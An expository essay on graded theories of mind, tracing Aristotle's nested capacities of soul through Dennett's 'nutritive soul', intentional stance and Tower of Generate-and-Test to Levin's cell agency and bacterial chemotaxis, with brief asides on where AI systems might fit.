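# Cognition built up from metabolism: Dennett's "nutritive soul" and the grading of artificial agents

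## Aristotle's layered souls and the terms of the debate

Some philosophers and biologists hold that minds grew out of older systems that keep living bodies going, such as metabolism and immune defence, and that agency, the capacity to pursue goals, comes in degrees. On this view, a bacterium swimming towards sugar is already doing something faintly like what a person does in walking to a shop. Some of these theorists have built scales and measures on this idea. Since the scales mostly describe what a system does, one can ask where they would place a thermostat, a language model (a program that has learned to produce text from a great deal of existing text) or an AI agent (a program in which a language model carries out tasks using other software). Placing a language model is difficult because in organisms each layer depends on the one below it, whereas a language model can summarise a contract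 without ever having had to feed itself.

The layered picture goes back to Aristotle. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett borrowed Aristotle's phrase "nutritive soul" for a body's self-regulating and self-protecting organisation. Aristotle meant something much closer to biology than the ghostly inhabitant of the body that "soul" now suggests, so the phrase sounds odd today.

### What Aristotle meant by a soul

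Aristotle (384–322 BC) spent years on biological research, and his psychology covered all living things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Psychology* (2000), he took the soul to be a general principle of life, so a cabbage has one too. In *De Anima (On the soul)*, he defined the soul as the first grade of actuality of a natural organised body.

Part of the definition rests on Aristotle's distinction between matter and form. A bronze statue consists of bronze (its matter) in a certain shape (its form), and the soul is to the body roughly what the shape is to the bronze. The words "first grade" refer to a second distinction, between having an ability and using it. A man who knows grammar still knows it when he is asleep. In the same way, the soul is the body's standing ability to do what living bodies of its kind do.

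Aristotle's examples are easier to follow than his definition. If an eye were an animal, sight would be its soul. An eye that has lost its sight is an eye in name only, like the eye of a statue. If an axe were a natural body, whatever makes it an axe would be its soul. But an axe has no soul, he added, because it cannot set itself moving or stop itself.

Aristotle held that the soul is the form of the body, not a separate substance inside it. He thought it pointless to ask whether soul and body are one, just as it is pointless to ask whether wax and the shape stamped into it are one. The wax can outlast the shape, so the two are different, but the shape cannot exist apart from the wax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places this view between a materialism that reduces life to its ingredients and Plato's dualism, in which the soul can leave the body and survive. Aristotle also held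 that a form needs matter suited to it, and he complained that earlier thinkers had fitted the soul into a body without specifying what kind of body it had to be.

### The three capacities and their nesting

Aristotle listed five powers of soul: nutrition, appetite, sensation, movement from place to place, and thought. He sorted living things mainly by three of them.

The nutritive capacity covers feeding, growth and reproduction, and it is the only capacity of soul that plants have. Aristotle also described it more abstractly, as the power that tends to preserve whatever has it. He distinguished it from fire, which also seems to feed and grow. Fire spreads as long as it has fuel, whereas an oak or a horse stops growing at a certain size, and he took this limit to be a sign of a soul.

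The sensitive capacity, which includes at least touch, separates animals from plants. Appetite comes with it, because whatever can feel can feel pleasure and pain, and so will want some things and avoid others. The rational capacity, for calculation and thought, belongs to human beings and, Aristotle allowed, possibly to other beings like or above them.

These capacities are nested. Plants have nutrition without sensation, but sensation never occurs without nutrition. Likewise, among the senses, many animals have touch without sight, but none has sight without touch. Mortal creatures that can calculate have all the other powers as well. Aristotle compared the series to geometrical figures, in which a square potentially contains a triangle because its diagonal divides it into two. He argued that a definition of "figure" covering both triangles and squares would explain little about either,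 and that a definition of soul covering both plants and people would have the same fault. He thought it better to ask what the soul of a plant is, and then what the soul of an animal is. Anyone who hopes to put all minds on one scale has to answer this objection.

Aristotle stated in Book II that the capacities nest, but he did not explain why until Book III, which the online archive Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces in J. A. Smith's translation. He argued there that everything alive needs the nutritive capacity, because whatever is born must grow, mature and decay, and none of this can happen without food. An animal that moves about also needs sensation because, unlike a plant, it does not live in its food supply. Without sensation it could not find food or avoid harm, and it would die before reaching maturity. Touch is the most necessary sense, because an animal has to take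 hold of some of the things it comes into contact with and avoid others. Aristotle gave less of an argument for why thought requires sensation, remarking only that a moving creature with a mind would be no better off, in body or soul, without sensation.

An animal must feed in order to go on sensing, and if it moves about, it must also sense in order to feed. Nutrition is the lower layer because plants live by it alone. Aristotle's argument also relies on the premise that nature does nothing in vain, which a modern biologist would not accept as it stands. Natural selection is a fair substitute, since wandering animals that could not detect food would have left few descendants. This explains why no such animals are around, but it does not prove that a thing with sensation and no nutrition is impossible.

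Aristotle's version of the layered picture, the oldest, already contains an upper layer that may not need the lower ones. He qualified his claim that the other powers need nutrition with the words "in mortal beings at least". He also thought that intellect, which on his account has no bodily organ, might be able to exist alone, though he had something eternal in mind, not a machine.

### How life and mind came apart

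In the seventeenth century, René Descartes's *Treatise on the Human Being* supposed the body to be "a statue or machine made of earth", which God equips with all the parts it needs to walk, eat and breathe. His *The Passions of the Soul* likewise attributes heat and movement to the body, and thoughts to the soul. The historian Des Chene (2002), in *Spirits and clocks*, explains that Descartes assigned the old nutritive functions to the body-machine and made the heat of the heart the principle of life, the same heat that occurs in fire or rotting hay. Aristotle had considered and rejected nearly the same explanation. Digestion became a question of mechanics, and no intermediate kind of soul remained between mind and matter.

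According to Godfrey-Smith's *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, life once served as a bridge between mind and matter, and several writers after Descartes, including Herbert Spencer and John Dewey, tried to restore it to that role. In his account, work on artificial intelligence then weakened the idea by seeming to show that a machine that was plainly not alive could carry out some parts of thinking. If such a system might one day do everything a mind does, the tie between life and mind could not be very close, and computation replaced life as the way to connect mind and matter. Progress in biology also made the concept of life seem less important. Once researchers could explain how organisms feed, develop, reproduce and evolve, they had little need for a theory of "life" over and above these activities, and the concept looked too loose to be of much use in the philosophy of mind.

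Godfrey-Smith thinks each of these developments was reasonable but part of the result was a wrong turn. He starts from two generalisations: everything that uncontestedly has a mind is alive, and every known organism with a metabolism does at least some sensing and responding that helps keep it alive. Neither proves much by itself. Until quite recently, everything that could solve problems was also an organism, so the available cases could not show whether problem-solving or being alive was what mattered for having a mind. Godfrey-Smith also concedes that sensing might be a useful extra that living things quickly acquire, with no stricter tie to metabolism. He further argues that present-day computers differ from living brains in what they do as well as in what they are made of.

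### The basic terms

The modern debate runs on a handful of words that come from different sciences and overlap in confusing ways.

*Metabolism* means the chemical processes by which an organism takes in energy and matter and uses them to build and repair itself. A child's body uses some of the bread eaten at breakfast for warmth and movement, and some for growth. A car burns petrol for energy but doesn't use it to make or repair its own parts.

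*Homeostasis* means keeping a vital variable within limits by correcting deviations. People sweat when too hot and shiver when too cold, which keeps their temperature close to 37°C.

*Feedback* makes such correction possible by returning the result of an action as an input that alters the next action. Someone adjusting a shower feels the water, turns the tap and feels the water again. Feedback can also amplify a change instead of steadying it. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, each round makes the sound louder until it becomes a howl. A thermostat uses steadying feedback, but it controls the room's temperature, and a cold room would not harm the thermostat itself. Whether this counts as homeostasis depends on how strictly one interprets the word "vital".

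*Information processing* means turning signals into other signals, or into actions, according to a rule. A supermarket till, for example, reads a barcode, looks up the price and displays it. An information processor need not be alive or have any stake in the result.

*Agency* is the capacity to pursue goals and to change what one does when circumstances get in the way. A cat that finds the door shut and goes round to the kitchen window shows agency, unlike a leaf that blows in through the same window. Theorists disagree about whether the goals must in some sense be the system's own or can be supplied by someone else.

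*Cognition* covers the processes by which a system takes in information, keeps it, and uses it to guide its behavior, such as remembering where one parked the car. How simple a process can be and still count as cognition is disputed. Godfrey-Smith cautiously calls simple activities "proto-cognitive", such as sensing an event and responding in a way that helps keep the system alive, and he doubts that the boundary is sharp.

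*Functionalism* is the philosophical position that what makes something a mental state is what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. Clocks are the usual comparison. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch share hardly any parts, but both are clocks because both keep time. If pain is like that, anything with a state that does what pain does has pain, whether it is made of flesh or silicon. Aristotle's examples of the axe and the eye resemble functionalism, since he too identified things by what they can do, but his demand for suitable matter fits it less well. Functionalism doesn't settle whether machines have mental states, because one still has to say how finely to describe what a state does. A watch and a sundial both tell the time, but a sundial doesn't work at night, so whether they do the same thing depends on how detailed the description is.

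### Origin, dependence and degree

The claim that nutrition is more basic than thought can mean that nutrition came first, which is a claim about origin, or that thought cannot exist without it, which is a claim about dependence. More loosely, it can mean that a creature that only feeds ranks lower on a scale because it has less of something that a thinking creature has more of, which is a claim about degree. The inquiry into graded minds depends on keeping these claims separate, but the words "higher" and "lower" make them easy to confuse.

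Aristotle himself distinguished origin from dependence. His *Categories* lists several senses in which one thing may be "prior" to another. In one sense, the prior thing is older. In another, the later thing requires the prior one but not the reverse. For example, there cannot be two things without there being one, but there can be one without there being two.

Aristotle claimed, in different books, that nutrition comes before sensation and that sensation depends on it. The order of origin appears in *On the Generation of Animals*, where embryos at first seem to live the life of a plant and acquire the sensitive soul as they develop, though scholars still argue about how literally to take this. A modern theorist would add evidence from fossils and family trees, and would probably say that metabolism is far older than nervous systems. But order of origin does not establish dependence. Builders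 raise a stone arch over a wooden frame and remove the frame once the last stone is in, whereas a house always needs its foundations. Thought might have needed metabolism only to get started, as the arch needed its frame, or it might still depend on metabolism, as a house depends on its foundations. The history of life on Earth would look the same either way.

What a thing needs in order to exist is a separate question from what caused it. Edelhoff's *Aristotle on Ontological Priority in the Categories* gives the example of Judy's happiness, which requires Judy whatever its cause. Some claims of dependence also hold only for certain kinds of things. A naturalist who knew only birds would conclude that no animal flies without feathers, and the first bat would show that the rule does not hold for all animals. Aristotle's phrase "in mortal beings at least" limits his claim in this way, and a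 rule drawn from organisms does not automatically extend to other things. Machines are a harder test of the rule than the bat, because a chess program with no metabolism can be interpreted in two ways. Either it thinks and the dependence claim is false, or the claim is true and the program does not really think. Choosing between these interpretations requires an account of thinking that, at least at first, leaves metabolism out of the definition.

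Aristotle's *The History of Animals* is the text for differences of degree. It describes nature as passing from lifeless things to plants and animals so gradually that no one can draw the exact line. Aristotle wrote that some psychological qualities in people and other animals differ only in quantity, while others are merely analogous. Where people have knowledge and wisdom, certain animals have some other natural ability akin to these.

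One system can have more of a capacity than another only if the capacity is the same in both. Differences of degree need not follow the order of origin. Blind cave fish, for example, have less sight than the ancestors they descend from. Two things can also differ in degree without either depending on the other, as when one phone has twice the memory of another. It is much harder to say whether a phone has more memory than its owner, because "memory" may refer to a different capacity in each.

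## Dennett's two gradings: the nutritive soul and the four kinds of creature

In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett (1996) graded creatures in two ways. One grading ranks the systems that control a body, from chemicals in the blood to a brain that can pick out a hawk in the sky. The other, which he called the Tower of Generate-and-Test, ranks creatures by how they find out what to do. Among animals the two rankings mostly agree, since the animals best at finding out what to do also tend to have elaborate nervous systems. But a machine could rank high on one and have no place on the other.

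### From body fluids to the brain

Dennett began lower down than Aristotle, with large molecules that copied themselves before cells existed. He argued that there are reasons for what such a molecule does, but that the molecule is unaware of them. He called these molecules robots and pointed out that people descend from them and are made of similar machinery. Since people are conscious, something made of robots can be conscious. This doesn't mean people are robots, just as descending from fish doesn't make them fish.

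The first cells added equipment for drawing energy and materials from their surroundings and for protecting and repairing themselves. Dennett called this organisation the nutritive soul, and like Aristotle's soul it is the way the body's parts work together. In an animal it includes the metabolic system, the immune system and repair processes. Dennett added defence against infection to Aristotle's list and left out reproduction, so his usage is closer to Aristotle's more abstract description of the nutritive soul as a power that preserves whatever has it.

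The nutritive soul works through many tiny switches, which conditions inside and around the body turn on or off. Signals between them travel as molecules in fluid, which Dennett compared to a postal service, reliable but slow. Some of the molecules do a job themselves, such as destroying a toxic invader. Others carry messages that make the heart speed up or the animal vomit when they reach the right organ. In some species the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain, responds to shortening days by releasing a hormone that starts the whole body preparing for winter. Plants also send signals through their fluids, but leave most adjustments to whichever part is affected. Such local control takes few resources and usually works well enough, but the parts can overcorrect together, as when everyone on a boat leans right at once because it has tipped left.

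Later, animals acquired an autonomic nervous system, the nerves that control the internal organs. Electrical pulses in nerve fibres travel much faster than molecules carried in blood, and fibres can connect parts of the body that the circulation doesn't link directly. The system did much the same job as before, controlling whether the body shivers or sweats and whether digestion waits because blood is needed elsewhere. Dennett denied that it was a mind and likened it to the nutritive soul of a plant.

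On Dennett's account, perception at a distance changed matters. Smell is an early and rather poor form of it, because drifting molecules carry little information about where they came from. Sound travels faster and more regularly, though it bounces off things. Light arrives almost at once and in straight lines. As much information falls on a pine tree as on a squirrel in its branches, but only the squirrel has millions of cells that take it in. He thought the main work of a mind was to anticipate, and an animal that can see things farther away can anticipate events further ahead. A rabbit that spots a fox across a field has time to run, which it would not have if it could detect only what touched its skin.

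The older layers kept working underneath. Dennett described the brain as a recent usurper of control that still serves the body that feeds it. He also noted that the lower layers can run alone, as they do in brain-dead patients on respirators. He called this a vegetative state, though doctors use that term for a different condition, in which patients usually breathe unaided. So life without a working mind is possible, though the reverse never occurs in animals.

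### Pseudoagents and the intentional stance

Dennett wrote that the nutritive soul was "not very much like a mind", but added that these old systems appear more mindlike the closer one looks. Their little switches resemble sense organs, and what happens when the switches flip resembles deliberate action, because information about the circumstances steers the outcome towards a goal. He saw the same resemblance in many artefacts and gave the thermostat as a familiar example of a "pseudoagent".

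Dennett reconciles the two remarks through the *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He contrasted this with the physical stance, in which one predicts from the laws of physics, as when one expects a dropped stone to fall, and the design stance, in which one assumes that a thing will work as designed. For example, one can set an unfamiliar alarm clock and trust it to ring in the morning without knowing anything about its circuits. This is quicker than working through the physics but riskier, since the clock may be broken.

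The intentional stance is quicker and riskier still, and it is most useful for something like a chess computer. One can predict the computer's next move by listing the legal moves, ranking them from best to worst, and expecting one near the top. When only one move avoids disaster, one can predict it with great confidence while knowing nothing about the program or the machine. Any competent player would make that move, and Dennett added that a ghost or an angel would too.

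Anything whose behaviour can be predicted in this way is, by his definition, an *intentional system*. Amoebas, thermostats, plants, chess computers and people all qualify, so the definition implies very little about what a thing has inside it. Dennett wanted to use the likeness between these systems to find their differences, and one way is to look at where the predictions fail. A sunflower turns as if it wanted the light, but it cannot cope with an umbrella in the way or prepare for the sun's return. A thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room to be at 20°C and believed it to be 17°C. If someone holds a candle under it, it will switch the heating off in a freezing room and cannot discover the mistake, whereas a person who felt the candle's warm air would look round the room.

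The word "pseudoagent" suggests that there are real agents, and Dennett wrote that all real goals ultimately spring from the predicament of a living thing that protects itself. An amoeba that heads for the richer end of a dish is seeking its own good, while an alarm clock serves the good of whoever set it. But he immediately added that the intentional stance works whether or not the goals are real, and that theorists need this tolerance to explain how real goals arose from something less. We therefore can't distinguish an amoeba from a thermostat by the stance alone. The distinction rests on his claim about living things, which he stated without much argument.

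The American philosopher John Searle would draw the line elsewhere, between the *original* aboutness of thoughts and the *derived* aboutness of words, maps and computer programs, which are about something only because people use them that way. The word "milk" on a shopping list refers to milk because the writer meant it to. Dennett replied that the brain is also a product of design, by natural selection, so its states have derived aboutness too. He imagined a robot in a supermarket with a note reminding it to buy a half-gallon of milk only if that costs less than two quarts. If engineers installed this rule, its meaning comes from them, but the robot has a better claim to be the author of the note's meaning if it worked the rule out from its own experience and might later drop it.

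In this reply, authorship is a matter of degree, and the robot need not be alive. That is in slight tension with the remark that real goals come from living, self-protecting things. The two can be reconciled, since the imagined robot also avoids harm while pursuing its projects and so has at least a rudimentary interest in its own survival. A program with no such interest would be a harder case for him.

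### One poisonous berry on four floors

To *generate and test* is to produce several candidates, try them, and keep those that do well. Dennett thought that all learning and design were versions of this process, and he ranked creatures by what they generate and how they test it. He called the scheme "outrageously oversimplified" and warned that its four levels do not correspond to four periods of evolution, since different lineages reached them at different times. His own examples cover many tasks, but the levels are easier to compare on a single task, here avoiding a poisonous red berry.

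*Darwinian creatures* are the lowest of the four kinds. Mutation and the shuffling of genes produce varied organisms, each with its behaviour fixed at birth, and the environment selects among them by killing some before they breed. Suppose that some birds hatch with a taste for red and others with a dislike of it. The birds that like red eat the poisonous berry and die. After enough generations nearly all the birds leave it alone, although no individual bird has learned to avoid it.

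One floor up, individuals can change their behaviour within their lifetimes. *Skinnerian creatures*, named after the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out different actions and repeat those that work. Built-in mechanisms called reinforcers select among the actions, making each more likely after a good result and less likely after a bad one. A Skinnerian bird eats a berry, falls ill, eats another a few days later, falls ill again, and gradually gives them up. It can learn this way only if the berries are mildly poisonous. A bird killed by its first berry is no better off than a Darwinian creature.

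The reinforcers must also favour behaviour that helps the creature survive. A creature that found sickness rewarding would keep eating the berries that made it sick until it died, and Dennett assumed that natural selection had removed such creatures. He thought psychologists had underrated this kind of learning since behaviourism, Skinner's school, went out of fashion. As evidence of its power, he cited the simple artificial neural networks of the 1990s, which started with more or less random connections and improved as feedback adjusted them.

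*Popperian creatures* can reject an action before performing it. The name comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who observed that foresight "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". These creatures select among possible actions using what Dennett called an inner environment, a store of information about the world that counts for or against each option. For example, a bird might explore a wood and learn which path leads to red berries and which to nuts, then fall ill after eating a red berry somewhere else. The next time it was hungry in the wood, it would take the path to the nuts, although neither path had ever brought it reward or punishment. A mistaken plan does such a bird almost no harm as long as its information is right.

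Experiments on rats in the 1930s and 1940s gave evidence of this ability. Rats that had wandered through a maze with no food in it later found food there much faster than rats new to the maze. Psychologists called this latent learning. Behaviourists tried to explain it by a "curiosity drive" that exploring satisfied. Dennett objected that this explains nothing, because it implies that every environment with something to learn in it is full of rewards. He thought mammals, birds, reptiles, fish and even many invertebrates were Popperian to some extent, and he expected any purely Skinnerian animals to be simple invertebrates.

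The inner environment only has to contain accurate information in a form that can rule out bad options in advance. It need not be a small copy of the world, and a stove represented in the head doesn't have to be hot. A flight simulator lets a pilot practise without risk, but Dennett pointed out that a pilot who had only read a book about emergencies would also be Popperian, and much better prepared than one who learned by trial and error in the air.

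*Gregorian creatures* get information from others. They are named after the British psychologist Richard Gregory, who noted that a pair of scissors both results from intelligence and gives some to whoever uses it. Some groups of wild chimpanzees fish for termites with prepared sticks, while others that have lived near termites all their lives have never discovered the technique. Words are the most powerful tools of this kind. A child can learn from her grandmother that red berries are poisonous without getting ill or seeing anyone else fall ill. She can also ask whether the berries are safe when cooked, a question that would not arise for a bird.

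On the top floor, people use words to generate options and test them by methods that others have worked out. Usually someone else has already made the error and suffered for it. This creates a new danger, because a false warning about a harmless berry spreads as easily as a true warning about a poisonous one. In *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind*, a talk in which he revised several of his views, Dennett (2013) compared the useless things that cultures hand down to fleas that parents unintentionally give their children.

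### Does the Tower need a metabolism?

The floors of the Tower are nested, much as Aristotle's capacities were. Skinnerian creatures are a subset of Darwinian ones, Popperian creatures of Skinnerian ones, and Gregorian creatures of Popperian ones. A person, for example, has inherited reflexes, forms habits through reward, thinks before acting and reads the labels on bottles. But Aristotle's lowest layer keeps the animal alive, whereas the Tower's ground floor is a way of finding designs by trial and error, and none of the four descriptions includes feeding or repair.

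If the nesting is taken strictly, every creature in the Tower has evolved by natural selection and so is presumably alive. But Dennett's reason for the nesting is historical. Natural selection happened to install the reinforcers that Skinnerian learning relies on. An engineer who installed them by hand would get the same sort of learning, and Dennett's use of artificial networks to illustrate conditioning suggests that he thought so too. Later writers have also read the Tower as a ranking of search methods. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) presents the Tower's levels as increasingly sophisticated ways of exploring an enormous space of possibilities. It adds that people now speed up evolution itself, for example through genetic engineering, so the methods of generating and testing also evolve.

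Every floor needs a test, and something has to make one outcome count as better than another. In animals, much of this comes from the nutritive soul. According to Dennett, a Popperian creature can screen its options by putting them to the body and seeing whether it reacts with nausea, dizziness or fear. A baby old enough to crawl hangs back from a sheet of strong glass over a drop, even when its mother calls and even if it has never fallen. A rat that eats a new food and is then given a drug that makes it vomit will afterwards avoid whatever looks and smells like that food. Both are wrong about the danger, since the glass would hold and the food was harmless, but too much caution usually does little harm.

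So the upper floors can use a metabolism but don't require one. The body is a convenient source of verdicts because, over a very long time, creatures whose bodies produced bad verdicts died. A designer can supply verdicts another way. Which floor an AI system then occupies depends on what we count as its generating and testing, but we can't tell from the floor whether the outcome matters to the system itself.

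### Speed, body chemistry and the ship's rudder

Dennett was not indifferent to what minds are made of, even if the Tower does not require a body. He was a functionalist, and he thought functionalism was obviously right about many things besides minds, such as hearts, which an artificial pump can replace. In his view, the job of a mind is to process information in order to control a body, but he complained that functionalists, himself included, had made that job sound too simple.

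In the oversimplified picture, the nervous system is a sealed network. *Transducers* at one edge turn inputs such as light or heat into signals, and *effectors* at the other edge turn signals into movements or secretions. Everything in between is pure signalling and could run on any material.

A ship's steering wheel may be far from the rudder it controls. Ropes, chains or hoses full of oil (or whiskey, Dennett suggested) can carry the helmsman's effort from one to the other. In modern ships, a thin wire can instead carry only information about how far he has turned the wheel, while a motor at the rudder supplies the force. Another wire can bring back information about the water pressure, so that the wheel stiffens in his hands. Once the connection carries signals and hardly any energy, the shipbuilder can use electrons in a wire, light in a glass fibre or radio waves interchangeably, as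 long as no signal gets lost or arrives late.

A few parts of the nervous system are like this. When disease destroys the nerve between the ear and the brain, surgeons can restore some hearing with a wire, so long as both ends match the living tissue they connect to. In general, however, the nervous system has no clear boundary. At the junctions between nerve cells, one cell releases molecules that drift across a tiny gap and fit into receptors on the next. Other molecules, called neuromodulators, alter how the receiving cell behaves, and chemicals from nerve cells also spread into the rest of the body. The system therefore has transducers and effectors at almost every junction. Evolution built the nerves on top of the older chemical controls, and the two constantly work together.

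This is one of the two reasons Dennett gave for thinking that materials matter. In principle, one could change every lock and key in the body, replacing dopamine and the other molecules with substances that did the same jobs, but so much of the body's information is stored in these particular molecules that nobody could do it in practice. Dennett also thought that the body held as much of a person's memories, values and talents as the nervous system did. This conflicts with the common view among philosophers that in a brain transplant the person goes with the brain.

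His other reason is speed. A brain that controls a body has to keep up with events. If a stone is flying towards a person's head, the nerves must detect it and move a heavy body out of its path before it hits, and signals carried by the blood would arrive too late. Dennett did not think human speed was special. Martians who thought a million times faster than people might take people to be as stupid as trees, and they would be wrong. A creature's signals only need to be fast enough for its surroundings, so a medium that is adequate for a plant can be too slow for a squirrel.

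Dennett didn't believe there were any other good reasons. Critics of functionalism had often insisted that silicon chips or beer cans tied together with string could never make a mind that feels. Dennett conceded that speed and body chemistry gave this claim some support, but argued that both considerations were functionalist, because the materials matter for what they have to do. Adrenaline contains no fear, just as whiskey contains no silliness, and it produces its effects only through the response of the rest of the body.

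The argument is persuasive about people, but it applies only to systems that have to control a body already full of chemical signals, a restriction Dennett himself described as a matter of "biohistorical fact". It explains why surgeons could not replace someone's nervous system with a computer and leave everything else alone, but not why a system that never had such a body should need dopamine. One could object that such a system wouldn't be doing the same things as a human mind. That objection is partly fair, but the disagreement then depends on how finely one describes what a mind does.

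### Neurons that have to earn their keep

*Kinds of Minds* describes nerve cells as very simple agents, each waiting for one kind of message and reacting when it comes. Dennett (2008) took some of this back in *Competition in the brain*. For thirty years he had defended a way of explaining intelligence without placing a little man, or homunculus, inside the head. The theorist replaces the little man with a committee of less clever ones, replaces each of those with a committee of still stupider ones, and continues until the members' jobs are so trivial that a machine could do them. Dennett still thought the method sound, but he now believed he had stopped one step too early, because a neuron has needs of its own.

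Dennett contrasted neurons with the parts of a computer. Every circuit in a computer gets plenty of power, and the software allocates processing time in an orderly way, so no part risks running short. People often feel that a computer could never care about anything, and he suspected that they had dimly noticed this. He thought silicon was as suitable for caring as any organic molecule, but a computer "doesn't have to care" because its internal economy holds no risks or opportunities for its parts. Neurons must compete for energy and raw materials, and those that build useful connections win. Dennett denied that neurons were conscious in any rich sense, remarking that if single neurons were conscious, so was athlete's foot.

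By 2013 Dennett had traced his old mistake to the logical neuron of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, a mathematical model in which a neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. Networks of these units can in principle compute anything, which had tempted him to think of real neurons as switches. He now called each neuron "a little agent with an agenda". Its ancestors had lived as free single cells for about a billion years, and he guessed that some neurons in the human brain had gone slightly feral, like escaped pigs, and regained their ancestors' initiative. This would make the human brain more creative than a chimpanzee's but also more prone to obsessions and delusions.

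As evidence, he pointed to how readily brain tissue takes on new functions. When the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich stitched a monkey's fingers together, the area of brain that had represented them separately shrank, and it recovered once he took the stitches out. In people who wear blindfolds, areas that normally handle vision begin to respond to touch. Dennett suggested that neurons without work stop receiving the chemicals that sustain them, and so take up whatever work they can find. This would explain the findings, but ordinary rules for strengthening and weakening connections might also explain them, without assuming that neurons seek anything. Dennett called the whole picture very speculative and said he would be thrilled if a fifth of it proved right.

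Even so, the revision brings Dennett's two gradings closer together. In 1996 he placed the nutritive soul underneath the brain, sending it signals. If his later view is correct, each neuron's struggle to feed itself is part of how the brain computes. On this view, brains differ from computers in how their parts are managed, so Dennett isn't returning to the idea that minds need special stuff. But he is adding a difference that his two reasons from 1996, speed and body chemistry, left out.

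### Clatterbuck on the gaps between the floors

The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck raised the difficulty that the Tower has steps, while evolution is supposed to be gradual. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, quoted her objection with approval. Darwin had hoped that the simple association of ideas, suitably enlarged, would lead from fish to human beings. Clatterbuck replied that it isn't obvious how "turning the knobs" on existing traits could produce human behaviour that seems unlike anything in closely related species. She also noted that Conwy Lloyd Morgan, an early student of animal minds, had thought a new kind of mind was needed at about the point where Skinnerian creatures give way to Popperian ones.

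Dennett admitted that he had said too little about how creatures get from one floor to the next. He called the four kinds "cartoons", closer to specifications for a mind than to accounts of how one works. He wanted to keep evolution gradual while marking plateaus, much as biologists mark major transitions in the history of life. To make this plausible, he had to describe something between two floors.

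His candidate was the rat that gives up a food after a single bout of sickness, which psychologists call the Garcia effect. In 1996 he had classed this rat as Popperian, but now he placed it between the Skinnerian and Popperian creatures. A strictly Skinnerian rat would need several bouts of illness, while a fully Popperian one would consult some model of what is safe to eat. The actual rat has a mechanism that quickly links the food's smell to sickness, so the smell alone puts it off next time. Dennett described this as a simple substitute for understanding that an experimenter can easily fool. He suggested that early Popperian creatures ranked their options by such immediate feelings of attraction or disgust, and learned some lessons more easily than others. He added that people still do this when they dismiss a hypothesis because they don't like the smell of it.

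The example shows that foresight is less sharply separated from trial and error than the Tower suggests. But it may not explain how a creature gets from one to the other. Quickly linking one smell to one illness is a much narrower ability than trying out plans in the head, and Dennett offered only a sketch for others to fill in.

Dennett had less to offer on the step to Gregorian creatures. He argued that understanding grows out of the use of words, since children use words long before they can say what a word is. Cooperation and shared attention could have developed alongside language, so neither had to come first. This removes one obstacle to a gradual account but doesn't explain why other animals with traditions of their own never developed language. Dennett could only suggest that something in the social life of human ancestors had favoured labels with many uses over simple alarm calls.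 Clatterbuck's worry about discontinuity remains strongest for this step.

### Cognition all the way down

Dennett's last major statement on the lowest layers was *Cognition all the way down* (Levin and Dennett, 2020), an essay written with the American biologist Michael Levin. They urged biologists to treat cells and tissues as agents with agendas, "even if unthinking ones". They observed that biologists already talk this way all the time, but insist that this is loose speech and that an antibody isn't really seeking anything. Levin and Dennett thought this caution had become too restrictive. Behaviourism had once stopped psychologists from explaining what people do by their hopes and beliefs, and in their view biologists were repeating the error with cells. Engineers, meanwhile, had been developing a respectable science of goal-directed machines since the 1940s.

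*The beginnings of purpose* (2020), a blog post about the essay, points out that the essay explicitly avoids calling such simple systems conscious, although the essay's title could suggest that cells have experiences. The essay's case is largely practical. According to *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020), a short summary of the essay, it argues that bioengineers who want to grow organs for transplant will fail if they try to direct every cell, and would do better to work with the cells' own ability to decide where to go and what to stick to.

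Both men gave examples in *Cognition all the way down*, a later podcast with the writer Melanie Challenger. Challenger asked what agency looks like in a cell, and Dennett answered that one should try to make the system make a mistake. A stone can't make one. If an experimenter can trick a system into a mistake, the system must be using information, and the kind of mistake helps to show which information it uses.

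Levin described work on tadpoles, whose eyes, nostrils and jaws normally move along regular paths as the animal turns into a frog. His group put these organs in the wrong places, but most of the animals still became largely normal frogs because the organs took new routes to the right positions. Levin takes this to show that the tissue is pursuing a goal, since it reaches the same end from different starting points. He also described flatworms, which can regrow a whole body from a middle slice. His group used drugs to change the electrical state of the cells, without changing the genes, and the slices grew a head at each end. When the group cut these worms again, the pieces also grew two heads.

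By Dennett's test, the worms had made a mistake, so something in the tissue must carry information about how many heads to build. That is a good reason to use the language of goals, and we have no such reason with a stone rolling downhill. The experiments support Levin and Dennett's claim that goal-directed behaviour extends to systems far simpler than a brain. But a thermostat also passes the test when someone holds a candle under it, so the experiments cannot by themselves show how much of a mind comes with such behaviour.

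The essay also changes Dennett's earlier scheme from distinct levels to a continuum. The Tower has four floors, and there had seemed to be some boundary, however blurred, between pseudoagents and real agents. Challenger summed up the later position as "a radical continuity of agency". A continuum needs some way of saying how far along it a thing lies. The intentional stance does not provide one, since we can predict both a flatworm and a chess computer by treating them as agents. Levin has since tried to supply one, most recently with Robert Chis-Ciure. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) locates the mark of cognition in how efficiently a living system searches for solutions.

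## How single cells regulate themselves, and whether that counts as cognition

*Escherichia coli*, a human gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, can find its way to food without a nervous system. Biologists call this behaviour chemotaxis and understand it almost molecule by molecule. This makes it a good test of the claim that cells pursue goals, because we can describe what happens inside the cell before arguing about whether any of it is cognition.

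### From receptor to motor

*E. coli* swims by turning long filaments, each with a motor at its base. While the motors turn counterclockwise, the cell "runs" forward in a fairly straight line. When they switch to clockwise, it tumbles and sets off again in a random direction. The cell cannot steer, but it can change when it tumbles. If it delays tumbling while conditions are improving, its runs towards food last longer than its runs away, and over time it drifts towards the food.

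The signal starts at receptors, proteins in the cell's membrane that bind to an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate. The receptors control CheA, a kinase (an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules). CheA passes phosphate to a small protein called CheY, which drifts to the motor and makes clockwise turning more likely. An attractant suppresses CheA, so less CheY carrying phosphate reaches the motor and the cell tumbles less often. Another enzyme, CheZ, constantly removes the phosphate from CheY, so old signals don't linger.

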